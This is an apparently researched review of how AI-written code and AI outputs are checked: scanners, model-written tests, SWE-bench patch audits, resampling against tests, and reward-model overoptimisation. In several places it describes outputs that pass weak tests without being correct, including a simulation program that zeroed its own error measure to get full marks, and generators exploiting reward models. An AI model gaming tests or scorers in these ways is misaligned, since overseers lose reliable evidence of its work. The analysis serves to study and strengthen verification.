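In *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing*, Peng, Wang and Zhu (2026) audited 3,700 Python and C programs written by five open models. *Metamorphic testing* changes a program's input in a way that should have a predictable effect, so the tester does not need to know the correct output. For example, adding an always-true condition to a database search should not make a secure program return more records. The researchers wrote nine such rules. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each rule would hold by reading the code rather than running it, and they reviewed a pilot set of 36 programs by hand.

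The judge found at least one violation in 68.8% of programs, while four scanners together flagged 34.2%. This does not mean the scanners missed half the flaws. Flawfinder, which searches C code for risky functions, flagged 823 programs for possible buffer overflows, more than the 785 in which the judge found one. CodeQL flagged only three of the 3,700 programs, though it flagged about 20% of Firouzi and Ghafari's samples, which came partly from the same collection of prompts. Some of this difference may be due to how Peng and colleagues ran CodeQL or matched its alerts to their nine rules.

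The scanners caught 44 of the 651 programs in which the judge found hard-coded passwords or keys, and none of the 536 in which it found missing authorization checks. The authorization result agrees with what Pourleyli and colleagues found. The task also mattered a great deal, as 94 of the 148 prompts led all five models to produce at least one violation. Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict this if some tasks are hard for every generator, but a judge that is too strict about certain tasks would produce the same pattern.

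### The unchecked multiplication

The highest miss rate in these audits comes from one line of C code:

`int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));`

The line reserves memory for *n* integers, which usually take four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, a result that reaches 2³² wraps around to zero. If *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, the product should be 2³² + 4, but the computer gets 4. The program then reserves space for one integer and may write more than a billion. A safe version checks that *n* is small enough before multiplying.

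*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts, and all seven produced this pattern. To compare scanners, the study used an earlier set of 250 programs written by five models from 50 prompts. Its reference check was COBALT, a tool that searches for suspicious code patterns and turns some into logical formulas. A solver called Z3 then looks for an input that would trigger the fault. COBALT flagged 162 of the 250 programs, and Z3 found such an input for 90 of them.

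Six scanners, including CodeQL and Semgrep, missed 88 of these 90. Semgrep flagged the other two only because they also used `strcat`, a risky function for joining text, so no scanner detected the faulty arithmetic. Changing the settings did not help. Cppcheck, a scanner for C and C++, found nothing even in its most exhaustive mode.

Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the company behind COBALT. The tool's patterns determined which flaws entered the comparison, so the 90 flaws excluded any that the scanners could find but COBALT could not. The result shows that the scanners miss most of what COBALT looks for, which is a much narrower finding than a 98% miss rate on vulnerabilities in general.

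The proofs also depend on assumptions about the program's surroundings. The formula lets *n* take any 32-bit value, though another part of the program may limit it. The formula also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On most current computers `sizeof` gives a 64-bit number, so the same *n* would request about four gigabytes instead of four bytes. Twenty-two of the 90 programs are in Python, whose ordinary integers do not wrap around, so the malloc example cannot represent them. Blain and Noiseux chose seven programs to attack and succeeded with six, four of them through memory errors. This shows that some of the flaws are real, but not what share of the 90 programs an attacker could exploit.

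Even without a shared benchmark, the scanners' results could plausibly agree because tool makers want to avoid false alarms. Blain and Noiseux point out that scanners typically look for known patterns or follow data from an attacker to a dangerous operation. A scanner could warn about every unchecked multiplication, but many of the warnings would concern values that can never become large enough to matter, so tool makers might all leave such a rule out.

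Blain and Noiseux say that public C code rarely includes the check. The models may have learned the same omission from it, although Blain and Noiseux did not examine any training data. If this explanation is right, the generators and scanners share a blind spot because both reflect ordinary programming practice. Telling the models to write secure code and guard against overflow reduced the share of programs that COBALT flagged only from 64.8% to 60.8%, with almost no change on memory allocation.

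### Models that recognize their own flaws

The same models did much better as reviewers. Blain and Noiseux gave each model its own programs in which Z3 had confirmed a flaw and asked it to look for vulnerabilities. One request timed out, and the models recognized 70 of the other 89 programs as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognized all 17 of its programs and GPT-4o recognized 12 of 18. A model that regularly produces a fault may therefore still notice it when reviewing code.

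Blain and Noiseux did not measure false alarms, because they gave the models only vulnerable programs. A model that flagged every program would have scored 89 out of 89. Le and colleagues found that two OpenAI models wrongly flagged about half of the secure code they reviewed. If Blain and Noiseux's models did the same, they would pass about 50% of secure programs and 21% of these vulnerable ones. By the Odds Law, a pass would then multiply the odds that a program is secure by only about 2.3.

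Asking the models to look for vulnerabilities may also have helped. GPT-4o repeatedly missed the open redirect, which shows that a general request for criticism is not always enough.

### The missing comparison with human-written code

High miss rates on AI-written code might only mean that scanners miss many flaws in any code. To test whether AI-written flaws are especially hard for scanners, a study would need to compare miss rates on human and AI programs written for the same tasks, using the same reference check. None of the audits above does this. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) offers a rough comparison by citing earlier research in which one leading scanner could flag about half of the real-world code changes that contributed to vulnerabilities. The miss rates in Firouzi and Ghafari's audit, 66% for CodeQL and 46% for Semgrep,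 fall on either side of half, but the languages, flaws and ways of counting probably differ.

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, come closest to the missing comparison. They collected 7,223 C++ programs by three open-weight models and 1,695 by people, all written for the same 851 programming-contest tasks. They checked the programs with two scanners and two stronger methods, sanitizers and ESBMC. Sanitizers, which the compiler builds into a program, report memory and arithmetic errors as it runs. ESBMC, a bounded model checker, searches for any input that would cause an error within a limited number of loop repetitions.

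| Check | AI-written programs flagged | Human-written programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck (scanner) | 38% | 45% |
| Clang-tidy (scanner) | 30% | 59% |
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC, where it reached a verdict | 57% | 60% |

The sanitizers flagged AI-written programs more than three times as often as human-written ones, while the scanners flagged them less often. After adjusting for program length and the share of tests passed, Mahmud and colleagues estimate that AI authorship roughly doubled the odds of a runtime error. This is consistent with the scanners missing more of the memory errors in AI-written code, but Cppcheck's overall rate is a poor measure of memory errors because most of its warnings are about style and quality.

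The human programs also had an advantage because the contest had already accepted them as correct, while no similar filter had removed faulty AI programs. The adjustment for test results should account for part of this advantage, but a contest may test solutions more thoroughly than the public examples that Mahmud and colleagues used.

ESBMC gave the opposite result. After adjustment, its odds of finding an error were about 25% lower in AI-written programs than in human-written ones. Among the programs that the sanitizers could run, ESBMC or the sanitizers flagged 1,817, but both flagged only 120. One possible reason for the disagreement is that ESBMC considers inputs that the contest rules exclude, much as COBALT lets *n* take any value. Whether AI or human code looks worse can therefore depend on the reference check.

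Mahmud and colleagues released every tool's verdict on every program, so others could calculate how often Cppcheck passed programs that the sanitizers flagged. The sanitizers flagged 614 AI-written programs but only 43 human-written ones, so the margin of error on the human miss rate could be as large as 15 percentage points either way. The comparison would also have to match warnings to errors, because a Cppcheck warning about an unused variable should not count as catching an error the sanitizers found.

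### Different kinds of flaws

People and models also make different mistakes, so the same scanner could miss a different share of the flaws in their code. In Mahmud and colleagues' study, the sanitizers found signed integer overflow about eight times as often in AI-written code as in human-written code, and writes or reads beyond a block of dynamically allocated memory about ten times as often. Out-of-bounds reads were more common in human-written code.

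*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared over 500,000 human-written Python and Java functions with versions by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. Semgrep flagged 5.6% of the human Python functions and between 5.7% and 8.0% of the AI versions. For Java, it flagged 3.0% of the human functions and between 6.1% and 19.6% of the AI ones. In Python, it reported 13,419 possible command injections in ChatGPT's code and 2,243 in human code. It reported more missing checks for unusual or exceptional conditions in human code (13,157) than in ChatGPT's (1,539).

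The study measured security only with Semgrep, so these figures could reflect differences in the flaws or in Semgrep's ability to find them. The AI-written Python functions averaged 4.5 to 6.9 lines and the human ones 12.7. A dangerous call may be easier to match in a short function than in one that passes data through other parts of a project. The models Cotroneo and colleagues tested are also well behind current ones.

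Using code from real projects avoids the problem of deliberately vulnerable test sets, but the labels often come from scanners. For *LLMVul*, Farhad and Dass (2026) collected 21,430 AI-attributed C and C++ functions from public software projects. They labelled a function vulnerable if at least two of three tools flagged it and safe if none did, which gave 1,540 vulnerable functions and 17,211 safe ones. They checked 100 of the flagged functions by hand but none of those labelled safe.

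The dataset therefore labels code as safe when all three tools miss its flaws. A detector trained on these labels would learn to accept such code, and a test based on them would count that as correct. Farhad and Dass suggest using the data to test whether detectors trained on human-written code also work on AI-written code. The data could show whether such detectors reproduce the three tools' verdicts, but finding the flaws that all three tools miss would require a different reference check.

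### Flaws that AI reviewers and scanners find

AI reviewers may be useful behind a scanner if they miss different flaws. Gnieciak and Szandala compared three language models with three scanners on ten small C# projects containing 63 known vulnerabilities. The models had F1 scores, which combine the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are correct, between 0.75 and 0.80, compared with 0.26 to 0.55 for the scanners. The models found more flaws but also raised more false alarms and often gave the wrong location. Their higher scores alone do not show that they caught the flaws the scanners missed.

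Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, give examples of differences in both directions. They work for Snyk, a security company, and used the 44 findings of its scanner, Snyk Code, in ten small JavaScript projects as the reference. Five configurations of Claude models reviewed each project five times. In one project, a function added a user-supplied identifier directly to the text of a database deletion command. All 25 model reviews reported this as a possible SQL injection. Snyk Code missed it, which Tal and colleagues consider a likely gap in their product.

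In the same project, the scanner found several places where the program used a stored filename without checking that it stayed inside the upload folder. The best-scoring model configuration missed all of these in every review. Across the ten projects, the models were good at recognizing familiar attacks such as command injection, but weaker at finding every instance of a repeated flaw and at noticing missing limits on resource use. The scoring was generous to the models because it gave credit for naming the right type of vulnerability even if the location was wrong.

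These examples show that each method can catch flaws the other misses, but not how many flaws both miss. Snyk Code's findings serve as the reference, so the results count no misses for Snyk Code and exclude any flaw that both it and the models overlooked. Counting those shared misses would take human review or working exploits on the same projects.

Repeating the AI review did little to correct its consistent mistakes. Nearly half of the models' findings outside the reference set appeared in only one of five identical reviews, so a majority vote would remove them. But a vote would have kept a false alarm in another project, where all 25 reviews reported SQL injection in a function that printed the command without sending it to a database.

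## Software tests that repeat or overlook the generator's mistakes

Running the program would have exposed that false alarm, because no command would have reached a database. A test runs the program on an input and compares the output with an expected result that a person or a model wrote. The test is useful only if the expected result is right and the input reaches the fault.

### One mistake written twice

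Suppose a shop's specification reads "Orders of $100 or more ship free; smaller orders pay $5." A model misreads "$100 or more" as "more than $100" and writes:

`def shipping(total): return 0 if total > 100 else 5`

The function is wrong only for an order of exactly $100. The table shows how four possible tests would treat it.

| Test | Faulty function | Correct function | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
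| `shipping(100) == 0` | Fails | Passes | Catches the mistake |
| `shipping(100) == 5` | Passes | Fails | Repeats the mistake |
| `shipping(150) == 0` | Passes | Passes | Overlooks the mistake |
| `shipping(150) == 5` | Fails | Fails | Raises a false alarm |

A test that repeats the mistake also causes trouble later, because it will fail as soon as someone corrects the function. Even a suite that looks thorough can easily overlook the mistake. Tests with orders of $50 and $150 would run the whole function and both outcomes of the comparison without finding it.

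*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on checking software written by AI agents, compares a mistake repeated in both the code and its tests to the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A second agent can write better tests only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's interpretation, for example from its code or explanations. Even in separate sessions, two copies of one model may misread a sentence in the same way. One of the paper's research questions is whether separate sessions are enough or the second agent must also be a different model.

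### Tests written before and after the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect of seeing the code. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempt tasks from three Python benchmarks ten times each. They kept programs that ran and gave wrong outputs but failed no more than half of the benchmark's tests, then chose the hardest fault among them for each task.

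In one arrangement, the model received the task, a faulty program presented as its own reply, and then a request for tests, all in one session. In the other, it wrote tests from the task description in a fresh session. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution.

Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description detected 25%. The difference ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and was statistically significant for all five models. Both sets of tests were run on the same faulty programs, so the difference cannot be explained by one set facing harder faults.

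In a separate comparison, tests written from both the code and the description had a fault detection rate only about two points higher than tests written from the code alone. Asking the model to summarize the code, reason step by step or check its own tests didn't help either. The detection rate remained 13 to 16 points below that of tests written from the description.

Neither the number of tests nor the choice of inputs explains the gap. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked its own work, it found fewer faults with 7,789 tests than with the 4,374 it wrote from the description. Tests written from the description detected the faulty behaviour more often than the other tests did, even though in many cases they triggered it less often. The other tests must therefore have triggered many faults but expected a wrong result. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check how often that wrong result matched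 the faulty program's own output.

Both detection rates are low partly because the experiment selected hard faults. The rates also don't count a test as a detection if it rejects both the faulty program and the correct one, so 86% and 75% are not exactly miss rates.

### Tests misled by real bugs

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, counted the model-written tests that repeat a mistake in the code the model read. They used 318 Java methods affected by 233 real bugs, along with the developers' fix for each bug. Eleven models wrote tests after reading the buggy version of each method and again after reading the fixed one. Two of the models did this both with and without extended reasoning. The researchers ran every test on both versions. They called a test *misguided* if it passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one,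 and *effective* if it did the reverse.

The Java method `StringUtils.equals` should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters. Java can store text in several kinds of object, and the buggy version of the method treats "abc" in one kind as different from "abc" in another. After reading this version, a model wrote a test that expected them to differ.

On average, a model produced 137.69 misguided tests from the buggy code and 16.46 from the fixed code, out of roughly 3,500 tests each time. It produced 104.15 effective tests from the buggy code and 304.08 from the fixed code. The difference in effective tests overstates how much the bug suppresses good tests, because the fixed code also gives the model the right answer.

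Other conditions in the study avoid this problem by never showing the model the fix. The model saw the buggy method, a description of the method's intended behaviour, both, or neither. It had written the description itself from the buggy code. In every case it also saw the method's signature and other parts of its class.

| What the model saw | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Methods with an effective test (of 318) |
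|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 138 | 104 | 45 |
| Description and buggy code | 146 | 122 | 52 |
| Description only | 113 | 187 | 73 |
| Neither | 64 | 95 | 55 |

When the model read the buggy code, it wrote more than twice as many misguided tests as when it saw neither the code nor its description. The number of effective tests rose slightly, but they were concentrated in fewer methods. The description was much more useful when the model didn't also see the code, even though the model had derived the description from that code.

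Hiding the buggy code does not remove all the overlap in errors. Models that saw neither the buggy method nor a description of it still wrote 64 misguided tests. They may have made the developer's mistake independently, been misled by similar code elsewhere in the class, or memorized the buggy version from public repositories.

Stronger models do not avoid the problem either. Models that wrote a larger number of effective tests from fixed code also tended to write more misguided tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. This is partly because some models write more tests of every kind, but the correlation between the share of effective tests and the share of misguided tests was still 0.72.

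### Reading the code and sharing a misreading

Both experiments varied what the test writer saw while keeping the faults the same. They show that a model's tests are worse at catching faults when the model has seen the faulty code, and Zhao and colleagues show that these tests more often require the faulty behaviour. This cause of overlap does not depend on a shared benchmark. It doesn't require a shared author either, since the Java bugs came from human developers. Having a different model write the tests would therefore not be enough to prevent the overlap if that model reads the code first.

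It is harder to determine how much the mistakes in code and tests still overlap when one model writes them in separate sessions. Measuring this would require having each model write tests from the description alone, then comparing how well those tests catch its own faults and other models' faults of similar difficulty. Konstantinou and colleagues do not report this comparison.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports some figures that suggest the remaining overlap can be large. Four recent models wrote test suites from a specification alone. The study ran each model's suites on a correct human implementation and on wrong implementations from projects where that model had made a mistake. Claude Fable 5's suites failed 13% of the wrong implementations, while 56% of its suites passed the correct human one. The suites appear to have accepted the model's mistakes more often than correct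 human code, as we would expect if its code and tests shared a misreading.

GLM-5.2's suites did much better at catching wrong implementations, rejecting 84% of them, but only 42% of the suites accepted the correct one. The Fable 5 result is also uncertain, since it comes from seven projects and has a 95% interval of 1% to 29%. A suite may also reject a correct human-written program over a detail the specification left open, such as a function's name.

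Sometimes the mistake is in the request itself. *Verification Trap* (2026) adds a false premise to the generator's prompt and gives the test writer either the same prompt or the original. Disagreement between the two sets of tests can serve as a warning. Outside an experiment, however, there may be no version of the request without the mistake to compare with.

### A comparison with human tests

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written tests on 29 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of the bugs (69%), while existing human-written tests detected five (17.2%). The difference is too large to be chance, but it may not mean that AI-written tests are better at finding bugs, because Gemini and the human test writers did not have the same information.

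Gemini received material from a store that included the bug's description and the patch that fixed it. The human tests were written before the bug was known or without reference to it. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as evidence for using AI to write tests when a bug is being fixed. The comparison is reasonable for that purpose, because a developer fixing a bug has the patch, but it does not show that AI is better at finding unknown bugs.

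The same model did much worse without such help. In the Java study, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an effective test for 51 of the 318 methods (16%) when it saw the buggy code, and for 74 (23%) when it saw only its own description. The languages and bugs differ, but these rates are much closer to the 17.2% for human tests than to 69%.

The human score is also hard to interpret. Vathana and colleagues included a bug only if at least one of the project's tests failed before the fix, so every bug must have had a test that exposed it. The 17.2% presumably leaves out tests that developers wrote for the fix, and including them would raise it. A fairer experiment would give human testers the same patch and description as the model. A researcher and the model did work from the same information on eight functions, but the study measured bug detection only on the 29 historical bugs.

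The tests differed much less in coverage. The human tests ran 84.8% of the code's lines and the AI tests ran 88.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. As in the shipping example, running a faulty line rarely reveals the fault unless a test uses an input that triggers it and checks for the correct result.

### Wrong patches that pass human tests

Human-written tests can also overlook an AI generator's mistakes, as many examples from SWE-bench show. In this benchmark, a model writes patches for real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and each patch is run against developer-written tests that the model cannot see. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected after human review.

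Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches by three coding tools. SWE-bench ran only the test files that developers had changed along with the original fix. Running all of each project's tests showed that 7.8% of the passing patches broke something else.

The researchers then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that give different results for the AI patch and the developers' fix. It found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. In one task, a geometry program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The AI patch removed the check when the setting was off, so the program also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary, which the original tests didn't cover.

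Wang and colleagues hand-checked a sample of 77 patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are incorrect, which inflates the tools' success rates by about six percentage points. The true share of incorrect patches could be considerably higher, depending on how many of the undecided ones are wrong.

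*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests. Its system first writes tests for code that the original tests do not check. It then has a language model write incorrect patches that still pass, and adds tests to reject them. The researchers ran the stronger tests on 11,041 previously passing patches by the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified.

The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.78%. Success rates fell by 14.56 percentage points on average. The agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro moved from second place to first with a score of 65.40%.

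All 30 agents changed rank, but many had nearly equal scores, so small score changes could reorder them. An earlier project that reduced scores by only 0.7 points changed 24 ranks. The overall order remained fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.82 between the old and new rankings.

Stronger tests can be too strict. Yu and colleagues found that their tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix, and they corrected these tests before calculating the figures above. Excluding those tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%.

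In one task, 25 patches from many agents failed when a database password was a number. The developers' fix converts the password to text before passing it on, but these patches do not. The original human-written tests tried only text passwords, so they missed the mistake every time. However, the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, does not mention numeric passwords, so the agents may have met the stated request and missed an unstated requirement.

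The developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to anticipate every way a different patch might fail. The tests could therefore miss many AI mistakes even if no generator had trained on SWE-bench.

### SWE-bench's current standing

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. One is that some tests reject correct work, and neither is that tests accept wrong patches. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Because these tasks were selected for difficulty, the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark.

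The other reason is that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of specific fixes. In one task, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Training on public code can therefore help a model pass a test without inferring the requirement from the task description.

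OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit judged about 30% of the tasks broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, human reviewers judged the main fault to be tests that could let incomplete fixes pass, while an AI-assisted review put the share at 4.1%. The benchmark's tasks were harder, but its tests were no better. Yu and colleagues had already found that stronger tests reduced scores on a sample of it by 16.46 points.

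*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish the results of its audits, any hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks.

### Resampling until the tests pass

Weak tests are a bigger problem when a system keeps generating programs until one passes. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of this repeated sampling, warned that unit tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers and can accept wrong programs. The chance that a wrong program passes grows with the number of attempts, even though each new attempt is no more likely to be wrong than the last.

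Suppose a model is given 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. On an easy task, each attempt has a 60% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. On a hard task, the chances are 1% and 4%. The system accepts the first program that passes.

| Attempts allowed per task | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
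| 1 | 61 | 6 | 9% |
| 2 | 85 | 11 | 11% |
| 10 | 105 | 35 | 25% |
| No limit | 117 | 83 | 42% |

The system finishes most easy tasks within a few attempts. After that, nearly all newly accepted programs come from hard tasks, where four out of five passing programs are wrong. If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is two attempts, even if generating programs used no resources.

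Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real models. They accepted programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, then used a much larger set of tests to judge whether those programs were correct. With the same four-to-one penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. Wrong programs increased steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but gradually for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference.

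One of the wrong programs was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they missed the error. Generating more programs cannot solve this problem, because the same tests check every program.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that a larger share of weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many times they tried. Under the Odds Law, a model that starts with more wrong answers will have a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted, even if the tests miss the same proportion of every model's errors. The finding therefore does not mean that weaker models' errors are harder to detect. Rajput and colleagues saw their checker miss a larger share of the stronger model's errors.

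Later findings conflict on how AI-written programs fail. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found that a single random test accepted 86% of the wrong programs written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 80% of those written by a 3-billion-parameter model. The choice of test made little difference. The paper concludes that wrong AI code tends to fail broadly rather than on particular edge cases. But a program that failed on most inputs would usually fail a random test, so the high acceptance rates suggest that many faults affect only a minority of inputs.

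Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests and left open what would happen if models wrote their own. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) examines CodeT, a method that looks for groups of programs and tests that agree. CodeT can select programs better than counting passed tests does, but it is still limited because the model is checking its own work. If most of a model's programs and tests wrongly treated a $100 order as too small for free shipping, they would form the largest agreeing group.

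Resampling can often get around a test that wrongly rejects correct work, because another correct attempt may pass, but it offers no way around a test that accepts wrong work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which audited the checks for a set of software-rebuilding tasks, found 24 defects that caused correct work to be rejected and two that caused wrong work to be accepted. One of those two let a fluid-simulation program that simulated nothing get full marks after a single output was renamed. The program calculated its answers from formulas in the specification and set its own error measure to zero.

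## Reward models and the errors that optimisation exposes

A system that resamples against a test suite can stop at the first program that passes, but a reward model gives each output a score, and the system can always search for a higher one. The more it searches, the more likely it is to find outputs that the reward model overrates. A later checker helps only if it does not overrate the same outputs.

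### From comparisons to a score

To train a reward model, developers show people two replies to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then adjust a language model that outputs a single number until the preferred replies tend to score higher. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer reply 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

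A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the reply, and a lead of two points to 88%.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. *Best-of-n selection* draws *n* replies from the generator and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

### Why the highest score is too high

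Suppose a reward model's score is a reply's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is right on average. But the highest-scoring of 100 replies is probably better than most and also has an error that raises its score more than most. Its score averages 3.55, and on average half of that is error.

The table also shows how a second reward model of the same accuracy would score the winner, depending on whether its errors are related to the first model's.

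| Replies to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Second model, unrelated errors | Second model, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.44 |

When a second reward model rescores the outputs that the first model scored highest, its scores are right on average if the two models' errors are unrelated. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the second model repeats half of the first model's overestimate, and if it is an exact copy, it repeats all of it. Comparing both models' scores with a separate measure of true quality therefore shows how much of the first model's error the two share.

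### The 2022 experiments and their substitute for the truth

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when optimisation continues for a long time. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a generator against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

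The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas describe the gold score. In both, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the generator's outputs have moved from where they started:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects the growing loss from overoptimisation. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before quality declined. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. A larger generator did not overoptimise more than a smaller one.

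Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike any the small model had learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for instance, the model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. The bell-curve example cannot explain the decline, because in that example true quality never falls as the score rises.

The experiment shows that a generator can exploit one scorer, but it cannot show that two scorers miss the same errors. It treated the gold scorer's scores as the truth, so it could not detect that scorer's errors, and no third scorer examined the outputs. All the reward models were also based on GPT-3, so outputs that exploited a weakness common to that family would have counted as good. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could keep the results from carrying over to real use. *Revisiting scaling laws for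 reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used newer and larger models and found a formula that explains 97% to 99% of the variation, but its gold scorer, which has 70 billion parameters, is also a reward model.

### Ensembles and pretraining seeds

If reward models make different errors, averaging the scores of several models should cancel some of those errors. Coste and colleagues (2023) used experiments with synthetic labels to argue that such *ensembles* are effective against overoptimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied a similar question using human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and drew more cautious conclusions.

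The researchers trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The five versions learned from the same collection of web text, but a random seed determined each one's starting parameters and which part of the text it saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each version into a reward model five times, using the same preference data but different seeds. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons.

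Each reward model then chose the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies, and the other reward models scored its choices. These are the average scores for the largest models, which have 3 billion parameters.

| Who scored the outputs | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, before selection | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| The model that made the choice | 2.88 | 2.29 |
| Models with the same pretraining, fine-tuned separately | 2.63 | 2.10 |
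| Models with different pretraining | 2.35 | 1.96 |

Reward models pretrained with a different seed from the model that chose the summaries scored those summaries 0.53 points lower than it did. Models that shared its pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning scored them only 0.25 points lower, so they repeated about half of the overrating that different pretraining exposed. That share ranged from 41% to 73% across the three model sizes and two tasks. Models with different pretraining seeds therefore share fewer errors, even when they are otherwise built the same way. Errors common to all 25 models would not show up in these figures.

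Ensembles of five reward models improved the results. According to a larger T5 reward model, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those from the unoptimised generator 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with varied fine-tuning and 90.0% for one with varied pretraining. In reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty, varied pretraining was clearly better than varied fine-tuning for the middle size (a score of 2.04, compared with 1.56) but made almost no difference for the largest (2.37, compared with 2.36).

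The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was checking, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. Checking with PaLM 2 revealed more overoptimisation, which suggests that reward models can inherit errors from a common preference dataset and then miss them when checking one another. But PaLM 2 also differed in size and design, and it compared replies by following a written prompt, so the data may not be the only reason.

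Some errors affected every reward model in an ensemble, so averaging the models' scores could not cancel them. After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data, whether preferred or not. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the generator had moved so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

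### Errors inherited from a base model or another judge

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the reward model keeps some of that model's preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible one-word answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. For two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

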